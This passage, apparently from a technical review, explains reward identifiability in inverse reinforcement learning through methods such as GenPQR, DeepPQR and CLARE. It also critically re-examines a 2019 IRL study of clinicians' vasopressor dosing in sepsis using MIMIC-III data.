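If waiting earns 0, the clinician seems to like treating unstable patients and dislike treating stable ones. If treating earns 0, the clinician seems indifferent to giving the drug, but dislikes leaving an unstable patient untreated and likes leaving a stable one untreated. Under the linear reward, the clinician dislikes giving the drug, and one stable day makes up for three doses. The reward for treating an unstable patient is therefore positive in the first account, zero in the second and negative in the third.

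The linear form is a stronger assumption than the two anchors, because it can conflict with the data. In world 2, where untreated patients recover anyway, no linear reward reproduces these probabilities, because treating in A would require a positive weight on the drug and waiting in B a negative one.

Choosing between the accounts requires knowledge from outside the dataset. The assumption that doing nothing earns nothing is plausible for a firm that stays out of a market. In the clinic, it implies that leaving an unstable patient untreated is immediately no worse than leaving a stable patient untreated, and whether that is true is part of what an investigator would want to find out. A purely mathematical rule has the same problem. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares representative of the family, which gives the estimator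 a definite target, but nothing in the behaviour implies that the demonstrator's reward is the least-squares one.

### Recovering a normalised reward with GenPQR

GenPQR, short for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward, is the method that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes. It accepts any normalisation of the form

Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s), with the sum running over all actions a.

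The analyst chooses the reference policy μ and the function g. If μ always waits and g is 0, waiting earns 0. If μ picks every action equally often and g is 0, the rewards in each state average to 0. The method then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action probabilities, and take their logarithms, u(s, a).
2. Estimate the Q-function of μ for the reward u − g, which satisfies Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′), with the sums running over next states s′ and next actions a′.
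3. Read off the reward r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s), with the sum running over actions b.

The normalised reward is the log-policy reward shaped by some potential Φ. Its average under μ must equal g, which gives a Bellman equation for Φ. The solution is the negative of the value of μ under u − g, so a single policy evaluation is enough to find Φ.

In the clinic, let μ be "always wait" and g be 0. Waiting in A leaves the patient in A, so Q(A, wait) = −4.6 + 0.5 Q(A, wait), which gives −9.2. Treating once and then waiting has a value of −0.02. The difference is about 9.2, which is the reward for treating in A in the second row of the table.

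Step 2 makes the normalisation itself depend on off-policy estimation, because the learner has to evaluate "always wait" from the records of a clinician who almost never waits with unstable patients. The reward for treating in A would be 6.1 instead of 9.2 if half of the untreated patients recovered at each step, and 4.6 if all of them did. Among 500 decisions about unstable patients, the learner can expect about five waits from which to estimate this recovery rate.

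### Coverage and rare actions in the error bound

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves a bound on the error of the estimated reward:

error in r ≤ √C_μ × [error in Q + (1 + γ√C/(1 − γ)) × error in u].

Each error is a root mean square over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. C_μ is the largest ratio μ(a | s) / π(a | s), so it is large if the reference policy often takes an action that the demonstrator rarely takes. C is the product of C_μ and two ratios that concern states. One is large if the data rarely contain states that μ visits in the long run, and the other is large if μ rarely visits states that the recorded actions lead to.

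With "always wait" as the reference policy, C_μ is 1/0.01 = 100 in the clinic, so the bound multiplies errors in Q by 10. Since C is at least C_μ, the bound multiplies errors in the log-policy by at least 10 × 11 = 110. These are worst-case factors, and the actual error can be much smaller. However, averaging over the data gives little weight to rare pairs. If a pair makes up 1% of the data and all other rewards are correct, an error of 1 in its reward produces a root mean square error of only 0.1.

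Rare actions also make the log-policy hard to estimate. If the classifier gives waiting in A a probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, the log-probability of waiting falls by 0.69, while that of treating changes by only 0.005. The full bound therefore multiplies the classifier's error by √(2/p), where p is a lower limit on both the true and the estimated action probabilities. At p = 1%, the factor is about 14. If the demonstrator never takes an action, the log-policy reward for that action is not finite, and the theory excludes this case.

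Software can still produce a number by clipping the probabilities. The GenPQR experiments kept them between 0.01 and 0.99, then rescaled them to sum to 1. If we assume world 1 and zero reward for waiting, and the clinician never waited in A and never treated in B, clipping at 1% would give treatment in A a reward of 9.2. Changing only the clipping threshold, to 0.1%, would raise that reward to 13.8.

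When the learner estimates Q by repeated regression, further errors come from stopping after a finite number of rounds, from the limited sample and from functions that the regression model can't represent. More rounds reduce the first error and more data reduce the second, but neither removes the third.

An analyst can lower C_μ by choosing reference actions that the demonstrator takes often, and GenPQR allows a different reference action in each state. In the clinic, using treatment as the reference in A and waiting as the reference in B lowers C_μ to 1.01. However, the normalised reward is then 0 for the usual action and −4.6 for the unusual one. This is the zero/minus-one reward multiplied by 4.6, so the reference actions with the best coverage produce a reward that restates the policy.

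### How GenPQR compares with DeepPQR

DeepPQR, the earlier method of Geng and colleagues, assumes that one fixed action, the anchor, has a known reward. It first estimates the anchor's Q-values, using only the transitions in which the demonstrator took that action. It then uses the action probabilities to calculate how the other actions' Q-values differ from the anchor's, and estimates the reward with a further regression. Geng and colleagues show that the anchor step matters because an error φ(s) in every Q-value of state s has no effect on the policy but shifts the reward by φ(s) minus its discounted expected value at the next state. Actions that lead to different states then receive different reward errors, which can look like preferences between the actions.

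GenPQR estimates Q from the transitions of all actions, so it should do better when the anchor is rare. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tested this in a simulation adapted from the DeepPQR study, with five actions, trajectories of 10 steps and a discount factor of 0.9. Both methods used the same policy estimate. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated reward, averaged over 100 runs.

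| Trajectories | Share of steps with the anchor action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The advantage was largest with little data and nearly disappeared when anchor actions were plentiful. In another test, the number of actions rose from 5 to 40 while the number of trajectories stayed at 2,500, and anchor steps fell from about 6,400 to 800. At 40 actions, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while both versions of GenPQR stayed below 0.5.

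These results support GenPQR as an estimator under conditions that suited it. The simulated demonstrator followed the softmax model, and the anchor action's true reward was 0, so the tests did not cover cases where the normalisation is wrong. Even the "rare" anchor made up 16% of the steps, far more than the clinician's 1%.

A comparison on 1,000 trajectories shows more directly that a reward can fit the behaviour well and still be far from the true reward. Five rewards came from the same estimated policy, so they had the same likelihood on held-out decisions, and those decisions could not have identified the best of the five. Their correlations with the true reward were 0.72 for GenPQR with a neural network, 0.69 for DeepPQR, 0.41 for GenPQR with boosted trees, 0.37 for the log-policy reward and −0.01 for the state-only reward from adversarial IRL.

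Outcome data can sometimes replace an assumed anchor. In a test with 20 actions, a second dataset recorded states and noisy measurements of the reward, but no actions. It came from the same behaviour policy, so GenPQR could estimate the average reward in each state from it and use that average as g. With 100 additional trajectories, this was about as accurate as using the correct zero-reward anchor. With 5,000, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 using the anchor. A hospital could do this only if it had measurements of what its clinicians value, which it usually lacks.

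### When any equivalent reward will do

The choice of reward within the family doesn't matter for some purposes, such as comparing policies. Shaping adds Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy that starts in s₀, so the difference between two policies' returns stays the same. In the clinic, treating once and then always waiting beats always waiting by 9.2 under all four rewards in the table. The log-policy reward is enough for this comparison, even though you can't tell from its individual values why the clinician treats. A hospital that only wants to rank policies under its present conditions can skip the normalisation, but it still needs the transition probabilities to evaluate the policies.

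Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this holds for the softmax model in general. With a correct model and unlimited data, the learned reward ranks all policies as the true one does, provided the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Under exact optimality, by contrast, knowing every optimal action determines which policies are best but usually not how the others compare. For the original clinician, who never errs and whose weights are 2 and −1, "always wait" and "always treat" both earn 0 in world 1. The zero/minus-one reward has the same optimal policy but gives −2 to "always wait" and −1 to "always treat".

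The choice of reward affects interpretation, as the different accounts of the clinician show, and also transfer to new dynamics. Suppose that better nursing care now lets every untreated patient recover in one step, so that world 1 turns into world 2. Treating and waiting then lead to the same state, and only their immediate rewards matter. The log-policy reward predicts that the clinician will still treat 99% of unstable patients. The prediction is over 99.9% under the reward that assigns 0 to waiting, 91% under the one that assigns 0 to treating, and only 1% under the linear reward.

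Observing the clinician after the change would help tell these rewards apart. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same demonstrator under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities, can determine the reward up to a constant. A dataset collected under one set of conditions lacks this contrast.

Even a small change in the discount factor can break the equivalence. Suppose two rewards differ by shaping with discount factor γ, and someone plans with γ′ instead. The shaping terms no longer cancel, and each step adds a leftover reward of (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′). If the discount factor changes by only 0.001 but Φ(B) is 10,000, every arrival in B earns an extra 10. Because behaviour places no limit on Φ, Skalse and Abate prove that transfer to a different discount factor cannot be guaranteed, however close the two factors are, as long as actions affect the next state.

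They prove the same for any change in the transitions if the reward may also depend on the next state. That theorem does not cover rewards that depend only on the current state and action, like those in the clinic, but such rewards can still fail to transfer, as the nursing example shows.

### Wrong models of the demonstrator

Everything so far assumes that the model of the demonstrator is correct. A perfect fit does not support that assumption, because the softmax model exactly fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability, with the log-policy as the reward. GenPQR would return a well-defined reward even if the clinician were following a protocol, misjudging the drug's effects or choosing by habit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that this reward need not be the one that drives the behaviour.

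Skalse and Abate ask which mistakes about the demonstrator are harmless. They study exact optimality, the softmax model with a bonus for randomising, and a Boltzmann-rational model, which applies the softmax rule to ordinary optimal Q-values without the bonus. If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, both softmax models tolerate only a wrong estimate of how noisy the demonstrator is, which just rescales the reward. If the reward only has to identify the optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any demonstrator who tries every action and chooses the best ones most often. Exact optimality tolerates no mistakes under either standard.

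In all three models, a wrong discount factor distorts the inferred reward, yet analysts often choose the factor for convenience. Suppose that the clinician's discount factor is 0.5 but the analyst assumes 0.9. A linear reward fits the choices in world 1 perfectly under either value, but assuming 0.9 lowers the weight on stability from 13.8 to 5.6 and leaves the weight on the drug at −4.6. A stable day then appears to be worth 1.2 doses instead of three. The weight on stability falls because a more patient clinician would count its benefits for longer, so a smaller daily benefit would be enough to justify treatment.

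Wrong transition probabilities cause similar errors, whether the probabilities come from the analyst's model or the demonstrator's false beliefs. If the clinician believes that untreated patients never recover, when in fact half of them recover at each step, an analyst who uses the true recovery rate will attribute the effects of that belief to the clinician's preferences.

Skalse and Abate measure such errors by removing shaping and differences of scale from both rewards, then computing a distance between them that ranges from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 is the distance between a reward and its negative. They prove that any mistake in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the distance is below 0.5. The same applies to mistakes in the transitions when rewards can depend on the next state.

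Small errors in the estimated policy can also reverse the inferred preference. A clinician who treats 50.1% of unstable patients and one who treats 49.9% behave almost identically, but their preferences may be opposite. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't solve this, because a large shaping term can make a reward large without strengthening the preferences it implies. GenPQR's bound, by contrast, is loosest for nearly deterministic demonstrators.

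These worst-case results show what an analyst can't guarantee, but not how large the error usually is. Restrictions on the reward can remove some of the problem cases, but only if the true reward satisfies those restrictions. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

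## Did the 2019 sepsis study find what clinicians want?

Lee and colleagues used their successor-feature method to investigate what clinicians are optimising for when they treat sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure, which clinicians can raise with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Before applying the method to hospital records, the researchers tried it on three standard control tasks, where they could check the results in a simulator.

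### Three control tasks

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Cartpole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing up to a given height. The IRL methods learned only from recordings of an expert's behaviour, using 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 episodes.

The study compared the successor-feature method with two older ones. LSTD-mu estimates feature expectations with a linear model. SCIRL (structured classification inverse reinforcement learning), developed by Klein, Geist and colleagues, trains a classifier to pick the demonstrator's actions and uses the classifier's weights as the reward weights, so it doesn't have to solve for one candidate policy after another. In the batch setting, though, it relies on the same kind of linear model as LSTD-mu.

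The successor-feature method came close to the expert's performance with about a tenth of the data that the older methods, LSTD-mu and SCIRL, needed. It also matched or beat a policy that simply imitated the expert, which outperformed the older methods. Lee and colleagues attribute LSTD-mu's results to recordings that left its linear system underdetermined, and SCIRL's partly to a heuristic that was hard to tune. Giving both methods standard kernel features instead of neural-network features made little difference.

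These results all measure how well the learned policies perform. The tasks have known rewards, such as one point for every step the pole stays up, so the study could have compared the learned rewards with the true ones, but it reports no such comparison.

### The patients and the doses

The sepsis records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. Lee and colleagues largely followed the set-up that Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* to search for better treatments. The cohort had 17,898 patients, of whom 2,315 (13%) died in hospital.

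Each four-hour step had 46 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. The five possible actions were giving no vasopressor or giving a dose from one of four bins, which were the quartiles of the doses in the data. The discount factor was 0.99.

The 2019 model included intravenous fluids and mechanical ventilation as features of the state, not as actions. Raghu and colleagues had earlier treated fluids as a second action alongside vasopressors, which gave 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The difference matters for interpretation because fluids can also raise blood pressure. A clinician who gives more fluid to avoid a vasopressor is making a trade-off, but the 2019 model represents the fluid as part of the patient's state rather than as the clinician's choice.

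### How often the policies matched the clinicians

The main quantitative test was action matching, the share of recorded decisions on which a learned policy chose the clinician's dose bin. Lee and colleagues measured it on a held-out fifth of the data, over three trials. They also counted how often the clinician's dose was among a policy's top three choices.

| Policy | First choice matches | Top three include the dose |
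|---|---|---|
| Regularised imitation (starting policy) | 80 ± 2% | 91 ± 1% |
| Successor-feature method | 79 ± 5% | 90 ± 3% |
| LSTD-mu | 39 ± 4% | 69 ± 3% |
| SCIRL | 36 ± 5% | 61 ± 4% |
| Plain imitation | 29 ± 5% | 58 ± 4% |
| Random | 20 ± 1% | 49 ± 6% |

All three IRL methods started from the policy and features of the regularised imitation network, which agreed with clinicians 80% of the time. LSTD-mu and SCIRL lost about half of that agreement, while the successor-feature method kept almost all of it.

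The comparison cannot establish that narrow coverage made the older methods perform worse, because the methods also differed in how they found the best policy for a reward. LSTD-mu used another least-squares method for this step, while the successor-feature method used a deep Q-network.

The reported chance rate of 49% for the top-three column is too low. Three different doses picked at random out of five would include the right one 60% of the time. Three independent draws would give 49% if they could repeat a dose, since 1 − 0.8³ is about 0.49. Compared with the 60% rate, the top three choices of SCIRL and plain imitation were no better than chance.

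The two best policies' second and third choices were also of little use when the first was wrong. The successor-feature method's first choice was wrong in 21% of cases, and its next two choices included the right dose in 11% of all cases, or about half of the misses. Picking two of the remaining four doses at random would also include the right one half the time.

### Would "no dose" have scored as well?

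An action-matching score is hard to judge without knowing how often the most common action occurs. If clinicians gave no vasopressor in 79% of windows, a policy of never giving one would also score 79%. Lee and colleagues include a random policy in their table but not a policy of never giving vasopressors, and they don't report the share of windows without one.

Other studies suggest the share was large. In the same cohort, Raghu and colleagues found that doctors seldom prescribed vasopressors unless a patient had a very high SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that most patients receive none, so a learned policy has few opportunities to differ from clinicians on the dose. In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), only 10.7%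 of patients received vasopressors in the first two hours after sepsis began, and 11.8% in the next two.

*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) points to a lower figure for another MIMIC-III sepsis cohort. The most common of its 25 dose combinations, the lowest range of both fluids and vasopressors, made up 27.1% of windows, and the rarest made up 1.9%, so the lowest vasopressor range must have covered between 35% and 62% of windows. However, the study may have defined its dose ranges differently.

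Based on these figures, the 2019 baseline could be anywhere from about 35% to almost 90%. Suppose that 79% of windows had no vasopressor and the rest fell equally into the four quartile bins. A policy that always ranked "no dose" first, followed by any two of the bins, would have a top-one score of 79% and a top-three score of 79% plus half of 21%, or 89.5%. The successor-feature method scored 79% and 90%. We can't tell from the published scores whether it had learned always to recommend no dose, because a policy that gets some doses right and misses others could produce the same two numbers.

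The 29% for plain imitation is also puzzling, because a classifier should at least learn to predict the most common dose. Either the doses in this dataset were spread much more evenly than the other studies suggest, in which case 79% is a real achievement, or the plain network was badly trained and made a poor baseline.

Even a genuine 79% could come mostly from easy cases. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) argues that some of the hardest decisions in medicine concern when to start a therapy. The moments when treatment starts are rare in a record made up mostly of untreated windows, so a policy can miss many of them and still match most decisions.

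### What the reward plots show

The reward's features were the hidden units of the imitation network, so its weights did not correspond to blood pressure or any other measurement. To interpret the reward, Lee and colleagues plotted it against three measurements that are often abnormal in septic shock. They drew one curve for giving no vasopressor and another for giving a high dose.

The inferred reward was higher for the high dose when blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or the platelet count was low. It was higher for giving no drug when blood pressure or platelets were stable. Clinical experts judged these patterns sensible. This kind of review can catch a badly wrong reward, such as one that favours high doses for patients with normal blood pressure.

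Its limitation is that a copy of the clinicians' policy would also pass. Suppose clinicians give a high dose to 50% of patients with very low blood pressure and no dose to 20%, but give a high dose to 1% of patients with normal pressure and no dose to 90%. The log-policy reward, which only restates these probabilities, gives the following values.

| Blood pressure | Reward for a high dose | Reward for no dose |
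|---|---|---|
| Very low | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Normal | −4.6 | −0.1 |

The reward is higher for the high dose than for no dose when blood pressure is low, and lower when it is normal, as in the published plots. Clinicians would presumably find this reward sensible too, because it describes what they do.

The plots also show the wrong kind of quantity for a study of what clinicians want. A clinician who gives a vasopressor for low blood pressure wants the pressure to rise, so a reward that described this goal would be higher in states with healthy pressure. A reward for giving the drug when pressure is low looks more like a treatment rule.

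The platelet plot shows the problem most clearly. Vasopressors do not raise platelet counts, so it would be strange for a clinician to choose a dose with that aim. But low platelets are common in severe sepsis, and patients with severe sepsis receive more vasopressors. The plot more likely reflects this correlation in the records than a clinician's preference.

It is also unclear how the features could produce curves that cross. The paper describes placing the hidden units and the dose side by side in one list. Taken literally, this would make a linear reward the sum of one term for the patient and another for the dose, so a high dose would change the reward by the same amount in every patient. Curves that cross for the same patients require features that depend jointly on patient and dose, such as a separate copy of the hidden units for each dose. The paper's appendix describes a construction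 of this kind for Mountain Car.

If the imitation network scores each dose with a weighted sum of its hidden units, its log-policy is those scores minus a number that depends only on the patient. A linear reward that uses a separate copy of the same hidden units for each dose has almost the same form, so it can come close to restating the policy.

Bica and colleagues object to hidden units more generally, because rewards built from them can't explain how one expert differs from another. Hidden units can also change from one training run to the next. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), a group that included all three of the 2019 study's authors, illustrated a related problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They grouped sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy from them. When they repeated this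 with different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. The 2019 study reports how much action matching varied over its three trials, but not whether the three learned rewards resembled each other.

### Is a regenerated policy more than a copy?

Lee and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have only copied the clinicians. They stress that the imitation policy is a starting point for finding the reward. The final policy comes from choosing the doses with the highest expected return under that reward. If it resembles the clinicians' policy, they argue, the method has found a reward that produces their behaviour through planning, rather than just mimicking it. They consider this step essential before interpreting a reward, "because otherwise we may be interpreting noise".

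The warning is sound, because a reward whose best policy matches only 39% of clinicians' decisions, as with LSTD-mu, is a poor basis for claims about what they want. Reproducing their behaviour is a reasonable minimum requirement, and by the study's own measure the successor-feature reward met it far better than the alternatives.

However, planning with a reward and comparing the resulting policy with the clinicians' decisions doesn't show whether the reward explains those decisions or only copies them. Given the zero/minus-one reward for the regularised imitation policy, a correct planner will return that policy, which matches 80% of the clinicians' decisions. This reward would pass the test with a slightly higher score than the learned reward, even though it only encodes the copied policy.

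Action prediction also shaped the learned reward through the features, the first candidate policy and one of the two stopping rules. Because the procedure selected for action matching throughout, the final action-matching score is weak evidence for the reward.

The study also lacked a reliable planner for the sepsis data. In Cartpole, the researchers could run a policy in the simulator and see whether it kept the pole up. For sepsis, they had only the deep Q-network's estimates, even for doses that similar patients had rarely received. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis experiments, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because the records contained no comparable patients who had gone untreated and the treated ones often died. The policy that the 2019 study attributes to its reward may therefore also reflect errors in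 the Q-network.

A simulation by Bica and colleagues suggests that a policy can match 80% of an expert's decisions and still perform much worse, because the decisions it gets wrong can matter much more than you would expect from their number. They knew the expert's true reward, so they could score each learned policy on it. In one setting, the expert scored −2.65. The successor-feature method matched 80.2% of the expert's decisions but scored −4.11, while a method that matched only 52.4% scored −4.51. Raising agreement from 52% to 80% thus closed only about a fifth of the gap to the expert. Their own method matched 89.5% and scored −2.79.

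The 2019 study shows that the successor-feature method can return a reward without losing the agreement it started with, which the two older methods couldn't do. It doesn't show that the reward is what clinicians want, because a treatment rule learned from the records could have produced the same scores and plots.

### Reasons that the records leave out

Clinicians act on information that a database may not contain. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that factors missing from their features could be confounders. Gottesman and colleagues add that no statistical test can show that a dataset includes every confounder, so researchers have to rely on medical knowledge.

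Komorowski and colleagues discuss a patient whose clinicians tolerated a mean arterial pressure of 50 mmHg, below the recommended target of 65, for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose. The researchers call this decision very unusual at face value and suspect that external factors explain it. An IRL method given only the measurements would have to treat the decision either as an error or as evidence that these clinicians cared little about low blood pressure.

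Care at the end of life may cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) found that clinicians gave patients close to death vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and that this share fell rapidly in the last ten hours. One plausible reason is that doctors and families had agreed to stop aggressive treatment. None of the 46 features in the 2019 study records such an agreement. A reward fitted to these decisions could therefore suggest that clinicians dislike giving vasopressors to the sickest patients, even if the clinicians were following the patients' wishes.

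Some of the missing information was in the database. The 46 features include no earlier vasopressor doses, although the current dose depends heavily on the last one. One patient may have normal blood pressure without any drug, while another has it only because of a steady infusion. If their other measurements are alike, the model assigns both patients the same state, even though giving no drug is right for the first and dangerous for the second. The softmax model can't account for this omission as random variation, because an infusion continues from one window to the next.

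Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such omissions in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* They modelled clinicians' decisions in four settings, including 20,932 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Simple models based on hand-made summaries did substantially worse without any of the patient's history. Adding a few recent values and summaries of the past made them competitive with more complex models.

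The four-hour windows lose information too. Raghu and colleagues averaged or summed the measurements within each window and took the highest vasopressor dose. If a patient's blood pressure falls and then recovers after the clinician starts the drug, all within one window, the record shows a fairly normal average pressure and a high dose. A reward fitted to such windows would understate how much low pressure influenced the decision. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it a compromise between the available data and the ability to follow rapid changes.

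### Clinicians who disagree

IRL usually attributes all the behaviour in a dataset to one demonstrator with one reward. The sepsis records combine the decisions of many clinicians, and Lee and colleagues note that even experts do not agree on the best vasopressor dose. They found that the method worked well only when the learned policy remained random, and they suggest that this disagreement is the reason.

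Suppose half of the clinicians start a vasopressor when mean arterial pressure falls below 65 mmHg, and the other half wait until it falls below 60. At a pressure of 62, the pooled records show treatment half of the time. No clinician is indifferent between treating and waiting at 62, but a softmax model with a single reward would represent the typical clinician as indifferent. The clinicians may disagree because they have different priorities or because they expect different effects from the drug.

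Disagreement is also useful because, when clinicians with different treatment thresholds see similar patients, the data show what happens both with and without treatment. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) look for small sets of clinical situations in which clinicians make very different choices, then trace the effects of those choices. They aim to recommend treatments, not to infer rewards, but in these situations the data also provide the most evidence about the consequences of an action that one clinician rejected and another chose.

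*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) drops the assumption of a single reward. One of the dissertation's methods groups demonstrations that seem to share a reward and learns a separate policy for each group, so it could separate cautious clinicians from aggressive ones. Another splits each record into stages and lets the reward change between them, which could distinguish the first hours of an emergency from later recovery.

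Extra rewards make a model more flexible, so better predictions do not show that the groups reflect real differences in priorities. The model could assign separate rewards to two groups of clinicians who have the same goals but treat different patients or act on different information that the data doesn't record.

### What later clinical studies checked

Researchers have since applied IRL to other treatments and tried new ways of learning the reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, for example, applies it to breathing support and sedation. In a comparison of methods, *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) lists the assumptions behind such work: clinicians' behaviour must reflect a coherent reward, and the records must cover enough expert decisions.

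Bica and colleagues came closest to checking a reward directly, but only in simulation, where they had set the true weights. They also applied their method to the records of 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics, and it matched 83.4% of clinicians' decisions, compared with 73.5% for the successor-feature method. Reducing the patient's temperature had the largest weight in the learned reward, followed by the white blood cell count.

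Bica and colleagues' reward is easier to interpret than the 2019 reward because its weights refer to predicted effects on two named measurements. They support it by pointing out that both measurements appear in medical guidelines on infection. But the same agreement would appear if clinicians followed the guidelines out of habit, without caring about these effects. Bica and colleagues claim only to describe how experts effectively behave, and do not assume that experts reason this way.

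Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) use learned policies differently in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*. They study sepsis care in 9,306 patient encounters from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, and in records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They learn a policy from one group of patients, apply it to another, and compare its choices with the treatment the second group received. They use patient outcomes, such as death or a blood pressure crisis, as a proxy for the reward.

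This comparison could show that hospitals treat similar men and women differently without establishing what any clinician wanted. Its evidence would come from differences between policies, despite the word "intent" in the title. Those differences could also come from features missing from the records, if those features vary between the groups.

*Smart Imitator*, published in 2025, deals with imperfect clinicians by sorting their policies into optimal, suboptimal and nonoptimal ones. It then applies these policies to a separate set of patient states and learns a reward that reflects their differences in quality. According to the paper, several rewards could explain the clinicians' behaviour, and its method approximates one of them. Because the ranking helps determine the reward, the reward reflects a judgement about which decisions are good as well as what the clinicians preferred.

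Islam evaluates the dissertation's methods mainly by the policies they produce, comparing them with simpler methods on three clinical datasets and on records from a tutoring system. The dissertation also includes a live trial, which the hospital studies lack. New students chose how to work on each problem, and a policy learned from earlier students' decisions intervened only when their choice differed from its own. After adjustment for earlier scores, these students scored higher on the final test than students under a policy trained on much more data. The trial is good evidence that the policy helps students learn, but it does not establish that the students' inferred reward was correct.

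Two papers from 2026 look for evidence of preferences in sources other than clinicians' treatment choices. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* learns a sepsis reward from comparisons between patients' trajectories, using written clinical narratives. It treats any reward function as an imperfect observation of the underlying goals. Narratives may include reasons that vital signs don't show, such as a decision to limit treatment.

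*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from cases in which clinicians override an AI system's recommendation. It contrasts this with earlier IRL work that compared individual clinicians with the consensus and treated departures from it as suboptimal. Unlike an ordinary treatment record, an override shows a specific alternative that the clinician saw and rejected. But an override doesn't show what the rejected treatment would have done, or whether the clinician had different goals from the system or knew more about the patient.

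## Do conservative methods and extra data correct the reward?

Conservatism, a standard defence against thin data in offline reinforcement learning, penalises states and actions that the data cover poorly. Two methods from 2023 use it in reward inference. CLARE, by Yue and colleagues, builds the penalty into the learned reward. Offline maximum-likelihood IRL, by Zeng and colleagues, keeps the penalty separate from the reward and applies it when the learner computes the best policy. Both methods use recorded transitions that did not come from the demonstrator.

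An earlier paper, *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, paired a learned reward with COMBO, an offline method that lowers the estimated values of simulated state-action pairs outside the data. Yue and colleagues tested a simple version, with COMBO inside maximum-entropy IRL. It scored at most 114 on each of four simulated robots, while the expert data scored at least 3,600.

### CLARE's reward loss

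CLARE first trains a transition model on all the data. It then alternates between updating the reward and improving a candidate policy inside the model. For the current candidate, the reward update lowers the loss

L(r) = Z · E_sim[r] − E_demo[r] − E_all[β · r] + Z · ψ(r).

- E_sim[r] is the average reward over the pairs that the candidate visits in the model. Lowering the loss pushes these rewards down.
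- E_demo[r] is the average reward over the demonstrations. Its minus sign pushes these rewards up.
- E_all[β · r] averages over the demonstrations and the diverse data together, after multiplying each pair's reward by a weight β(s, a). A positive weight raises the pair's reward, and a negative weight lowers it.
- ψ(r) keeps the reward from growing without limit. Yue and colleagues use the square of the reward.
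- Z = 1 + E_all[β] keeps the terms in balance.

If every weight is zero, the loss is that of ordinary maximum-entropy IRL inside a learned model.

When each pair has its own reward and ψ is the sum of the squares, setting the derivative to zero gives

r(s, a) = ½ (target share − simulated share).

The simulated share is the fraction of the candidate's visits in the model that go to the pair. The target share is the pair's share of the demonstrations plus β times its share of all the data, divided by Z.

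Suppose the weights are zero in the clinic and the candidate always waits. If untreated patients stay unstable in the model, the reward is 0.25 for treating in A and −0.5 for waiting there. If they recover, the rewards are 0.25 and −0.25. Treating gets the higher reward in both cases, but the true rewards are −1 for treating and 0 for waiting. No other candidate would reverse the learned order. Waiting in A never occurs in the demonstrations, so its reward cannot be positive. Each patient can receive only one treatment in A, so the candidate's share of that state-action pair cannot exceed the demonstrator's, and the reward for treating cannot be negative.

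### The bound on the return gap

Yue and colleagues choose the weights by minimising a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator:

J(demonstrator) − J(π) ≤ C · E_sim[model error] + 2 · d(simulated, recorded) + 2 · d(recorded, true).

J is a policy's average discounted reward per step, and true rewards lie between −1 and 1. The model error of a pair is the total variation distance between the real and the learned next-state probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. The second term uses the same distance to compare the candidate's simulated visits with the recorded demonstrations. The third compares the recorded demonstrations with the demonstrator's true visits, so it shrinks with more demonstrations.

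The constant C is 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.99. An average model error of 1% therefore adds 1.98 to the bound. The gap can never exceed 2, so the inequality is informative only for very accurate models. It also concerns only the policy's return and does not include the learned reward, so a small bound is compatible with any reward that would produce the same policy.

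### Where the weights move the credit

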